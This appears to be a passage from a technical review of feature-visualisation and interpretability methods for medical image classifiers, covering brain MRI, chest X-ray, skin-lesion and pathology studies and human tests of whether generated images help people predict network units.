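The algorithm starts with a trained network, and small datasets affect how that network is trained. Researchers with few scans usually start from ImageNet weights and either freeze them, training only a new classifier on top, or retrain the whole network. Some of what the generated images show may then come from ImageNet. Mukaj found patterns from the original networks still present after retraining on skin lesions. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification*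 (2018), Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to avoid leftover detectors for cats and dogs. For tissue samples, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) uses UNI, a large network trained on images of tissue samples.

Image priors are probably the greatest danger. MACO takes its spatial-frequency strengths from everyday photographs, which would give an X-ray the wrong amount of detail. A generator trained on scans could do more harm, because it might draw a convincing rib or tumour that reflects nothing the classifier has learned. *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which studies Alzheimer's disease, mentions the option of starting the search from a real scan. The anatomy then looks right because it comes from the starting scan, so only the changes to that scan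 are evidence about the network.

### A planted signal in brain scans

Eitel and colleagues took scans of 1,854 mostly healthy people, 1,005 women and 849 men, from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. They trained a network with five convolutional layers to classify the scans by sex. Nobody knows exactly what such a network should detect, so they also created two tasks with a known answer. They selected 136,080 two-dimensional slices from the scans and drew an artificial lesion on about half of them. In one dataset the lesions were circles with blurred edges, and in the other they were squares with sharp edges. A two-dimensional version of the network learned to distinguish slices with lesions from those without.

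They then generated images for channels in every layer, starting from noise. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies for the two classes.

| Task | Balanced accuracy | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred circles | 99.61% | Round spots in layer 2, a honeycomb of circles in layer 3 |
| Sharp squares | 99.35% | Square spots in layer 2, nearly square rectangles in layer 3 |
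| Male or female | 92.22% | Blurrier textures that remained ambiguous |

In the first layer, all three networks produced wavy stripes, much like those in the early layers of networks trained on photographs. These stripes contain no information about the task. The shapes of the lesions began to appear in the second layer and were clear in the third. The images even reproduced the soft edges of the circles and the hard edges of the squares.

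The planted lesions help to explain the failure on the real task. With the sex classifier alone, vague images could mean either that the search doesn't work on brain scans or that the network has learned something nobody could draw. With the lesion networks, the search recovered shapes that Eitel and colleagues had planted, so it can work on brain scans.

However, the planted task was much easier. The lesion networks were trained on flat slices and had far more examples. A generated image can also repeat a compact shape like a square many times, which it can't do with a small difference in proportions across the whole brain. Success with squares is therefore weak evidence that the method would reveal the signs of Alzheimer's disease. Eitel and colleagues suggest that the sex classifier may just need more data. They also propose testing a disease with a distinctive sign, such as progressive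 supranuclear palsy, in which the shrunken midbrain resembles a hummingbird in profile. This would be a good step between an artificial square and a diffuse disease.

They knew the shape of the lesions when they looked at the images. A stricter test would have been to ask people who didn't know the shape to guess what the network had learned.

The settings may also have limited the method's results. The study applied most transformations only at every 50th of 256 steps, about five times per image, whereas *Feature Visualization* applied them at every step. Rotations, shifts and resizing left visible artefacts at the edges. (The "jitter" in this study is a random change of brightness, not a shift.) Some channels produced an almost uniform image. Eitel and colleagues suggest that the network may have more channels than it needs, but it could also be that the search never started because the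 channel had no gradient.

### Chest X-rays

Carloni trained VGG16 networks for two tasks on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays, using 86,524 images for training and 25,596 for validation. The first task was to detect whether an X-ray showed any of 13 abnormal findings, and the second was to identify the patient's sex, which an anonymised scan would ideally not reveal. For each task, Carloni trained one network with frozen ImageNet weights and retrained another end to end.

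| Task | Only the last layer trained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding or none | 66.76% | 68.98% |
| Male or female | 79.79% | 95.81% |

Retraining improved the accuracy but made the class visualisations more abstract. The sex classifier is more troubling because its accuracy of almost 96% means it must have learned a reliable difference, but the generated images gave no usable clue to what it was. The images from the frozen networks were somewhat easier to interpret, perhaps because the networks' channels still detect features of everyday photographs. If so, the clearer images aren't better explanations of how the network classifies X-rays.

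Carloni points out that chest X-rays look alike. An average of more than 86,000 of them still shows a spine, two lungs and collarbones, so the network has to separate classes by subtle differences. The generated images also changed more with the optimiser's settings than those from classifiers trained on photographs, which makes it harder to know which version to trust.

To get better images, Carloni built a prior from X-rays and minimised

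L = L_C + λ₁L_H + λ₂L_N + λ₃L_S + λ₄L_F,

where L_C is minus the activation of the class. The other terms penalise an unusual distribution of brightness (L_H), unrealistic noise (L_N), differences between the left and right halves (L_S) and wave strengths unlike those of an average X-ray (L_F). Carloni could not find a good balance between them, and the images generally became no easier to interpret.

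Some of these terms could have made the images worse. Suppose that pneumonia brightens a patch of one lung to 0.8 while the matching patch in the healthy lung stays at 0.2. The symmetry term adds a penalty of (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 for each pair of pixels. The search can avoid this penalty by fading the pneumonia or by adding a matching patch to the healthy lung, which would make the anatomy false.

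The wave strengths have a less obvious flaw. MACO measures the strengths in each image and then averages them, whereas Carloni averaged the X-rays first and measured the strengths in the result. If the difference between two pixels is 0.3 in one scan and −0.3 in another, its average strength is 0.3, but the difference in the averaged scan is zero. The target therefore contains too little fine detail, which a subtle diagnosis may depend on.

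### Skin lesions

Van Molle and colleagues trained their network on 12,838 close-up photographs of skin from the public ISIC archive, of which 928 showed malignant lesions. They enlarged each channel's activation map and laid it over real photographs in green, rather than generating images. The overlay shows where a channel responds, but the viewer has to work out why.

In the last two convolutional layers, the researchers found channels for the left and bottom borders of a lesion, for darker areas inside it, and for pale or pink skin, all of which dermatologists look at. Other channels responded to hair, reflections, gel and rulers, which have no bearing on the diagnosis. They found no channel that precisely picked out dots, globules or blood vessels, which dermatologists also look for. The researchers matched channels to features by their own judgement, and the network was a modest classifier.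 Its AUC was 0.75, meaning that it scored a random malignant lesion above a random benign one three times out of four.

Mukaj retrained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 on ISIC data and generated images from them. By Mukaj's own reading, images for the last layers seemed to show irregular growth and pigmentation, and those for the malignant class were more complex and vivid than those for the benign class. Mukaj also compared how the networks processed the generated images and real malignant lesions, and the similarity was too low for the images to fully pass this check.

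The pictures may be unclear partly because the classifiers were weak. On a test set of 392 photographs, the three networks had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.72. The most accurate network classified 83.2% of the photographs correctly, whereas calling every lesion benign would have been correct for 92.9%. Accuracy is a poor measure when only 28 lesions are malignant, but networks like these may still have learned little about melanoma that an image could show.

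### Tumours and lung ultrasound

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for instance as tumour or healthy tissue, so it has no single class score to maximise. In *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams*, Couteaux, Nempont and colleagues (2019) instead chose one neuron in a network that outlines liver tumours in CT scans and maximised its activation. Like DeepDream, their method starts from a real image, but it also plots how measurable features of the image change during the gradient ascent. If the tumour becomes rounder as the activation rises, the network is probably sensitive to roundness, whereas a flat curve suggests that it is not.

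*Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* reports that the curves showed sensitivity to brightness and to how spherical the tumour was, in line with medical knowledge. A network trained on real tumours was more sensitive to clinically relevant features than a network trained on synthetic tumours, and the latter also relied on other features. Measurements are less open to wishful thinking than a viewer's impression of a picture. But someone has to choose the features beforehand, and brightness might rise partly because gradient ascent tends to add contrast.

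Natekar and colleagues note that researchers have rarely applied activation maximisation to segmentation networks, especially in medicine. Other methods have given more definite results for brain tumours. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) describes a study that used network dissection and found separate channels for the whole tumour and its core. In another study, researchers worked with a radiologist and traced a path from edges in the lower layers to the tumour in the upper ones.

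For lung ultrasound, *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) reports that activation maximisation highlighted B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate lung disease, in images for COVID-19. The paper presents this result as preferable to the broader heat maps of Grad-CAM, an attribution method. However, a narrower highlight may look more precise without reflecting the network's behaviour more accurately. The reported accuracy of 94% is for the training images.

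### Rulers, hair and other irrelevant cues

Generated images can reveal irrelevant cues that a classifier has learned from everyday photographs. Carloni's images for "hammer" and "screw" contained fingers and hands, like the arms attached to the dumbbells generated in 2015, and those for "llama" contained wire fences like those at a zoo. Viewers can easily tell that a fence isn't part of a llama, but they often can't tell which patterns in an X-ray belong to the disease. Carloni's attempt to find out how the network recognised a patient's sex failed for this reason.

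Mukaj looked for such cues directly, using photographs that contained hair, stickers, pen marks, rulers or fluid. The five channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer that were most active for these photographs were also the most active for the whole dataset. It was hard to tell whether the images generated from these channels showed artefacts. Ranking channels by total activation was probably the wrong way to find a ruler detector, since a channel that responds to skin will rank near the top with or without a ruler. Comparing each photograph's activations before and after erasing the ruler would have been more informative.

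Van Molle and colleagues used activation maps to identify channels that respond to rulers and gel. They say that the maps don't establish a causal link between these channels and the diagnosis, and later layers may ignore the channels. To test for a link, they could have pasted rulers onto photographs of benign lesions and checked whether the malignant score rose more than it did for a blank strip of the same size.

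None of these medical studies used a generated image to expose an irrelevant cue and then confirmed it with a separate test. Attribution came closer in a breast MRI study described in the 2020 review, where heat maps showed that a network had learned artefacts of image preprocessing. The researchers changed the preprocessing and the training, which was sensible but didn't measure how much the artefacts had affected the predictions.

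Researchers could test whether feature visualisation reveals a classifier's faults by training a network on skin photographs in which rulers appear only beside malignant lesions. They would confirm that the network relies on the rulers by pasting them into some photographs and erasing them from others. They would then ask dermatologists who don't know about the rulers to find the fault from the generated images.

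## Medical concepts and maps, judged by experts

Eitel and colleagues, Carloni and Mukaj all interpreted their generated images themselves. For *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (March 2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues instead asked four pathologists to label such images and measured how often the pathologists agreed.

### Class images and atlases of tissue

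The network was UNI, a vision transformer trained on tissue samples. Gustav and colleagues left its weights unchanged and trained a linear layer to turn its class token into class scores. They trained one such layer for nine kinds of tissue found in colorectal cancer slides, such as fat, smooth muscle, mucus and tumour, and three more for sets of five, eight and eleven cancer types. Each image patch shows a square of tissue about 0.11 mm wide.

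For the class images, they maximised the logit of each class for 8,192 steps, starting from random Fourier coefficients. The atlases follow the recipe of Carter and colleagues, with one generated image for each average of similar activations, but they differ in three details. The activations are those of the class token in layer 14 of 24, the map comes from a projection method called t-SNE, and the search minimises

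‖f(x) − f*‖²,

the squared distance between the activations of the generated image, f(x), and the cell's average, f*. The tissue atlas has 100 cells and the cancer atlases have 400. Gustav and colleagues chose layer 14 after inspecting all the layers, because earlier ones mostly encoded simple structures and later ones were more fragmented.

The four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled real patches, class images and atlas cells. They gave each image a single class or marked it as uncertain.

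### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

People who label images at random still agree sometimes, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. For each image, one counts the share of pairs of raters who chose the same label. If P is the average of these shares and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Suppose four raters label four images as fat or muscle. They all say "fat" for the first and "muscle" for the second, and they split three to one on the other two, once in each direction. Four raters form six pairs. All six pairs agree on each of the first two images, and three of the six agree on each of the other two, so P = (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. Each label makes up half of the answers, so Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and κ = (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

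In the table, "coarse" means that all adenocarcinomas (cancers that arise in glandular tissue) count as one group.

| Images | Labels to choose from | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real patches | 9 tissues | 0.75 |
| Class images | 9 tissues | 0.31 |
| Tissue atlas | 9 tissues | 0.58 |
| Atlas of five cancers, coarse | 4 groups | 0.82 |
| Atlas of five cancers, fine | 5 cancers | 0.59 |
| Atlas of eight cancers, coarse | 4 groups | 0.30 |
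| Atlas of eleven cancers, coarse | 7 groups | 0.37 |
| Atlas of eleven cancers, fine | 11 cancers | 0.11 |

If the pathologists had used all nine tissue labels equally often, the fall from 0.75 to 0.31 would mean the share of agreeing pairs dropped from 78% to 39%. They still recognised some class images fairly consistently, including fat, with its large, empty-looking cells, and lymphocytes, with their small, densely packed nuclei. They had more trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around a tumour, which also contains long, thin cells and takes up the same pink stain.

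The study's abstract compares a kappa of 0.82 for coarse cancer groups with 0.11 for fine subclasses, which exaggerates the effect of finer labels because the two figures come from different atlases. Finer labels lowered kappa from 0.82 to 0.59 within the five-cancer atlas, and from 0.37 to 0.11 within the eleven-cancer atlas. The choice of cancers mattered at least as much. The coarse versions of the five-cancer and eight-cancer atlases both have four groups, but kappa was 0.82 for the five-cancer atlas and 0.30 for the eight-cancer atlas. The groups in the five-cancer atlas are adenocarcinoma, lymphoma, sarcoma and melanoma, which look quite different, while those in the eight-cancer atlas include two kinds of kidney cancer. The 0.11 figure also depends on the formula used. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows for missing labels, was 0.24 for the same atlas.

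### What agreement says about a network

High agreement means that pathologists see the same thing in a picture, but they could all be wrong. If all four called an image made for smooth muscle "connective tissue", their agreement would be perfect. Gustav and colleagues therefore also compared the labels with the class each image was made for. Accuracy was moderate to high for the nine tissues but low for the eleven cancers.

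Even a correct label doesn't establish how the network reaches its decisions. Everyone may recognise lymphocytes in an image while the network relies partly on the colour of the stain. The study explicitly treats the images as exploratory summaries of what the network has learned, not as causal explanations.

The researchers also compared the pathologists' labels with labels derived from the classifier. For each atlas cell, they used attribution to calculate which class the cell's activations supported most. On the tissue atlas, these labels agreed with the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another, so what the pathologists saw in a cell was related to how its activations affected the classifier. Agreement was weaker for the finer cancer labels.

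### Real ambiguity or lost detail?

Pathologists also disagreed more about real patches when the classes were more alike. Gustav and colleagues conclude that the overlap in their atlases reflects real similarity between the tissues, not an artefact of the visualisation. The five-cancer atlas fits this conclusion. Agreement was lower with its finer labels, which differ from the coarse ones only in separating colon from rectal cancer, and these two look very similar under a microscope.

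However, a method that loses fine detail would produce the same pattern. The classes that pathologists find hardest to tell apart in real tissue often differ only in fine detail, so blurring would harm them most. The parallel between real and generated images is therefore consistent with both explanations.

Other results in the study suggest that the class images lose detail. The nine tissues are equally ambiguous in real patches and class images, yet kappa fell from 0.75 for the patches to 0.31 for the images. The classifier for eleven cancers was right for 86% of patches, with an AUC of 0.99, so UNI's final layer contains information that separates them. That information may not yet be available in layer 14, it may disappear when dissimilar activations are averaged, or the image search may fail to reproduce it. In the study, later layers gave more detailed images that looked more like real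 tissue. Alternatively, the images may contain the relevant differences but pathologists don't recognise them.

Pathologists could help settle this by labelling a few real patches from each atlas cell as well as the generated image. If they agreed about the patches but not about the image, the problem would be the method. Training a linear classifier on layer 14 would also show how well that layer separates the classes. For now, lost detail is the better explanation for the poor class images of tissue, and the cause of the 0.11 is unresolved.

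### Concept vectors

Researchers can start with a concept doctors already look for, instead of generating an image and asking a doctor to name what it shows. Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, do this for concepts that are either present or absent. Researchers collect images with and without the concept, such as a striped texture, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and moving activations along it makes them more like those of striped images.

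Many medical signs are matters of degree. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, therefore replace the classifier with a regression. If c(x) is a measurement on image x, such as the average area of the cell nuclei, and Φ(x) is the layer's activations, they look for the vector v that best fits

c(x) = v · Φ(x) + error.

They then scale v to length one. The fit is judged by R², the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains on images it was not fitted to. A good fit shows that the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. To find out, they calculate the sensitivity of the output f,

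S(x) = v · ∂f/∂Φ,

which estimates how fast the output rises as the activations move along v. Suppose that a layer has two channels, the vector for nucleus area is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the tumour score for one patch is (0.5, −0.1). Then S is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so a shift towards larger nuclei would raise the tumour score for this patch.

Two scores summarise the sensitivities over many images. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S is positive. The bidirectional relevance score of Graziani and colleagues is

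Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S).

With sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and an R² of 0.6, the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1, and Br is 1.2. The last step divides all the scores by the largest absolute value, so they lie between −1 and 1.

Their main example is a ResNet-101 that detects breast cancer in tissue patches with 92% accuracy. They fitted the vectors on 300 other patches with hand-outlined nuclei. With so few patches, a regression on every channel at every position can easily fit noise. Keeping only each channel's maximum over all positions raised the R² for nucleus area in a late layer from 0.46 to 0.60.

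| Measurement of the nuclei | TCAV score | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Texture contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Texture uniformity | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Texture correlation | 0.01 | −1 |

A more regular texture almost always lowered the tumour score, which fits what pathologists look for. Larger nuclei are also a warning sign, but their effect here was weak and inconsistent. They raised the tumour score for only about a third of the images, though Br was still slightly positive, presumably because a few of those increases were large. Graziani and colleagues say their explanations are in line with clinical guidelines, but this claim is more convincing for texture than for size.

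Because Br divides by the standard deviation, a tiny effect that is the same for every image gets an enormous score. The final scaling then gives at least one concept a score of 1 or −1, even if none of them matters much. The sensitivities themselves are safer to interpret, but the vector for nucleus area may partly capture something that usually accompanies large nuclei, such as crowded cells.

The method worked better on the retinal blood vessels of premature babies, where the network was a retrained GoogLeNet. For vessel diameter, R² reached 0.80 in layer mixed3b. In a control experiment on handwritten digits, replacing the real measurement with random numbers gave an R² of zero or less, as expected.

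### Sparse features of patients' neurons

Concept vectors can find only concepts that someone chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, but someone must then determine what each feature means. In medicine, there are several ways to check these interpretations.

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied neurons grown from the stem cells of healthy people and of patients with inherited Parkinson's disease. Fluorescent dyes marked the nuclei, the mitochondria (which supply energy), the lysosomes (which break down waste) and dead cells. They trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 images to distinguish healthy cells from three kinds of mutation, and withheld the dye for dead cells. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the network's 512 channels and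 checked the features in three ways.

The first check used the withheld dye. A regression predicted each image's rate of cell death from the sparse features better than from the original channels. For one mutation, in the gene LRRK2, R² rose from 0.288 to 0.345. This is good evidence that the features contain biological information, because nobody had trained the network on cell death. But the regression uses all the features together, so it doesn't confirm the meaning of any single one. It also had many more inputs with the autoencoder's 8,192 features than with the 512 original channels.

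For the second check, they used activation maximisation, which generated images with recognisable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. This is one of the few uses of feature visualisation to check sparse features in medicine, although the researchers judged the images themselves. The autoencoder they used for interpretation had a strong sparsity penalty and left 72% of the variation in the activations unexplained. A classifier trained on its features was still 88.2% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the original channels, so the features kept most of the information that distinguishes the mutations but lost much of the other information in the activations.

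The third check compared the images with measurements of gene activity in other cells. No cell had both an image and a gene measurement, so an algorithm matched the two datasets by their overall shape. Without access to the labels, the algorithm matched healthy and mutant cells correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Park and colleagues also report that image features predicted the activity of matched genes with an R² above 0.7. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm had already paired similar images with similar gene profiles. That would make the profiles predictable from the images even if the pairing were biologically wrong.

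### Cell counts, language models and pathologists

In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared single features with cell counts. They expanded the 384 numbers that a pathology transformer produces for each patch into 3,072 features, then found the one that correlated best with each cell type. The correlation was 0.70 for plasma cells, 0.63 for lymphocytes, 0.38 for macrophages, 0.37 for cancer cells and 0.21 for fibroblasts. For plasma cells, the best of the original 384 numbers reached only 0.29. A similar transformer trained on ImageNet had no features that tracked cell types well, so these features probably come from training on tissue.

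A correlation of 0.70 means that the feature accounts for about half of the variation in plasma cell counts, while 0.21 accounts for only 4%. The counts also came from another AI model, so the two models might share mistakes. The best of 3,072 features is also more likely to match the counts by luck than the best of 384. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) addresses this last problem by sorting every network's sparse features into the same number of groups before comparing them with patterns of gene activity that identify cell types.

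In radiology, researchers have relied more on language models to check features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on MedCLIP, a network that matches chest X-rays with reports. They measured correlations and how concentrated each feature's responses were, and had MedGemma, a medical AI model, name the features. By these measures, the sparse features were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) similarly reports features that follow anatomy and can be described in language. Automatic naming can cover thousands of features, but a fluent name is weak evidence of what a feature represents until a radiologist has compared it with the images.

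*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, by Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (June 2026), presents PICASSO, a system that involves pathologists directly. Its autoencoder learned around 10,000 regularly active features from 120 million patches of 32 cancer types. With just 30 features active per patch, it explains over 80% of the variation in the network's output. In pathology, looking at the patches that most activate a feature is often not enough, because each patch contains so much. The researchers therefore turn up one feature while holding the others fixed, and a diffusion model generates tissue matching the new values. When they turned up a "lymphocyte" feature, more and more lymphocytes appeared.

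Pathologists confirmed that the features matched recognisable structures. A series of images that differ in one respect is easier to interpret than a single generated image. But the diffusion model is a strong image prior, so some of the detail may come from the model rather than the feature. The pathologists were also collaborators on the project, so a blind test would be more convincing. The same system can also increase a feature's strength and record how a diagnostic classifier's output changes. This measurement doesn't depend on the generated image, so it is better evidence about the classifier.

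### Removing named features from a prostate cancer grader

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, published in November, combined expert labels with a test of whether the network uses the features. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands, which they sort into patterns 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the most severe. The system works as follows:

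1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on a pathology transformer's activations for 4,048 biopsies.
2. Take 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. Continue training the autoencoder so that a few features predict what share of the pathologists marked each spot.
3. Name the selected features after these structures. This gave names to 69 features.
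4. Train a second network to grade the tissue from all 2,048 features.

The experts' labels shaped the features, so a match on the same kind of data would prove little. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore tested the features on biopsies from another hospital, where the map of cribriform glands had an AUC of 0.849. The test covered only 21 patients, so the uncertainty was large (95% interval 0.72 to 0.98). The researchers also repeated the training seven times, three of them with a new autoencoder. Five of the six maps had almost the same accuracy each time, but the map for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands) varied from 0.72 to 0.86.

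To test whether the grades depend on the named features, the researchers set those features to zero before the grading step. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named set in size and in how often its features were active. The table shows how the number of places assigned to each pattern changed on 100 slides.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Random features removed |
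|---|---|---|
| 3 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the random sets matched the named ones in how often they were active but not in how strongly. In tumour tissue, the 69 named features typically carry 42% of the total activation, so removing them takes away more of the grader's input than removing a random set does. Another result still suggests that the effect is specific. When the researchers removed the features for well-formed glands, which belong to pattern 3, the grader assigned 52% more tissue to pattern 4, which general damage would be unlikely to cause. When they removed all the named pattern 4 features, about half of the pattern 4 results remained, so the grader also relies on unnamed features.

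### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

Suppose a system assigns part of a biopsy to pattern 4, and a pathologist must decide whether to accept this. The methods differ in how much they help with that decision.

| Method | What the pathologist learns about this biopsy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Class image | Nothing, because the image is the same for every patient | Pathologists often disagree about what it shows |
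| Activation atlas | Which kinds of tissue the network represents similarly | Fine differences between cancers are hard to recognise |
| Concept vector | Whether larger nuclei, for example, would raise the score | Limited to concepts that someone has measured |
| Named sparse features | Where the system detects each structure, and how the grade changes without it | Some of the evidence has no name |

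Class images and atlases are more useful to the people who build or approve a system. If the class image for a tumour showed pen marks, they would know what to investigate before any patient was involved. A concept vector gives an answer for each patient, but a sensitivity of 0.22 does not show whether the nuclei in the patient's biopsy are large, so the pathologist would have to check that separately.

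A map of named structures is the easiest to act on, because the pathologist can compare it with the tissue. If the map marks cribriform glands where there are none, the pathologist has good reason to reject the grade. The removal test is harder to interpret. If the grade stays at pattern 4 without the cribriform features, the system may be relying on other named structures, on valid evidence without a name, or on a scanner artefact. Artefacts are a real concern because the system agreed less well with two of three pathologists on images from one of the three scanners tested. Zafeiriou and colleagues have not yet tested whether pathologists grade more accurately with the maps and the removal test than without them.

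## Whether the images help people predict a network

Clarity ratings, such as those for VITAL and EnergyDPS, and agreement among pathologists measure whether people recognise what a generated image shows. People can recognise it and still be wrong about the network. For example, the first image for unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a suggested that the unit detected dogs' heads. Anyone who believed this would not have expected it to respond strongly to a spoon that looks like fur.

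A prediction task checks for such mistakes. People study an explanation of a unit, then guess how the unit responds to images they have not seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as

utility = P(correct prediction with it) − P(correct prediction without it).

The second term matters because people can often guess well without an explanation. An accuracy of 80% with explanations gives a utility of 0.30 if people would score 50% without them, but only 0.05 if they would score 75%.

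### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such test for units inside a network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). On one side of the screen, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel, and on the other side nine that activate it very little. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's responses to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and participants picked the one they thought activated the channel more. The reference images were either all photographs or all generated with the settings from *Feature Visualization*.

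In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels from nine layers. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with generated images and 92% with photographs. With no reference images they were close to 50%, the chance level, so the generated images did help, though less than the photographs. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

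The second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 lay people on 80 channels from five layers, and also varied the number of reference images. It found no significant difference between the two groups, though it could have missed a modest one with groups this small.

| Reference images | Generated | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

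Channels that the researchers picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that published pictures do not come from unusually interpretable units.

Reference photographs may have an advantage because the answers are photographs too. If the references show spaniels on lawns and so does one of the new photographs, a participant can match the lawns without knowing whether the channel responds to grass, fur or ears. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That is a fair reason to test with photographs, but a participant can still choose correctly by noticing things that merely accompany the feature.

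### Covering part of a photograph

Separating a feature from what accompanies it is supposed to be the strength of optimisation. If generated images do show the causes of a unit's response, people who study them should be able to predict what happens when someone hides one of those causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this as follows:

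1. Take a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel.
2. Cover a square of 90 × 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels beneath it, and record the activation for every possible position of the square.
3. Keep two copies, one with the square where it leaves the activation lowest and one where it leaves it highest.
4. Show participants the reference images and ask which copy activates the channel more.

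Both copies show the same dog on the same lawn, so the participant can no longer choose between them by looking for a dog. If the channel responds to floppy ears, the participant has to know that hiding the ear reduces the response more than hiding a paw does.

The study had 323 crowdworkers, with a separate group of 50 for each type of reference image. Accuracy was 68% with generated images and 60% with none. It was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and generated images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. All four kinds of reference image were significantly better than none, but generated images had no significant advantage over the others.

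Careless participants are an unlikely explanation, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63% without any reference images.

The result counts against the claim that generated images help people better understand what causes a unit to activate. The images may still contain causal information that people fail to extract. The square also covers about a sixth of a GoogLeNet input, so it may hide an ear together with half the head, in which case a finer understanding of the unit would not improve a person's score. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit the test's precision.

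### Larger and newer networks

Later networks might be easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, because they have more neurons and could give each feature its own unit instead of mixing several in one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from 6.8 million weights in GoogLeNet to 89 million in ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

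With photographs as references, people were about 80% accurate for every network. They were no more accurate on any other network than on GoogLeNet, and were less accurate on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. People were more accurate with photographs than with generated images for every network where the study compared the two. The study had no generated images for vision transformers because the researchers knew of no accepted way to make them.

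Generated images were more useful for helping people predict a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than an ordinary one. This fits the idea that adversarial patterns spoil many visualisations. Photographs still helped far more, even for the adversarially trained network.

### A score without human participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, q⁺ and q⁻ the two new photographs, and s the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

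p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. Suppose q⁺ has similarities of 0.60 to E⁺ and 0.30 to E⁻, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The expression in square brackets is then 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. With α = 6, p is σ(2.4), or about 0.92. The Machine Interpretability Score of a unit is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

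The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 for single units, close to the highest value that the noise in the human data allows, and 0.98 for averages over whole networks. In a stricter test, the researchers used the score to choose the remaining units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 that it predicted would be easiest and hardest, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

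The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. GoogLeNet had the highest score. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54), and most of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units. During training, a ResNet-50's average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replace them with more complex ones.

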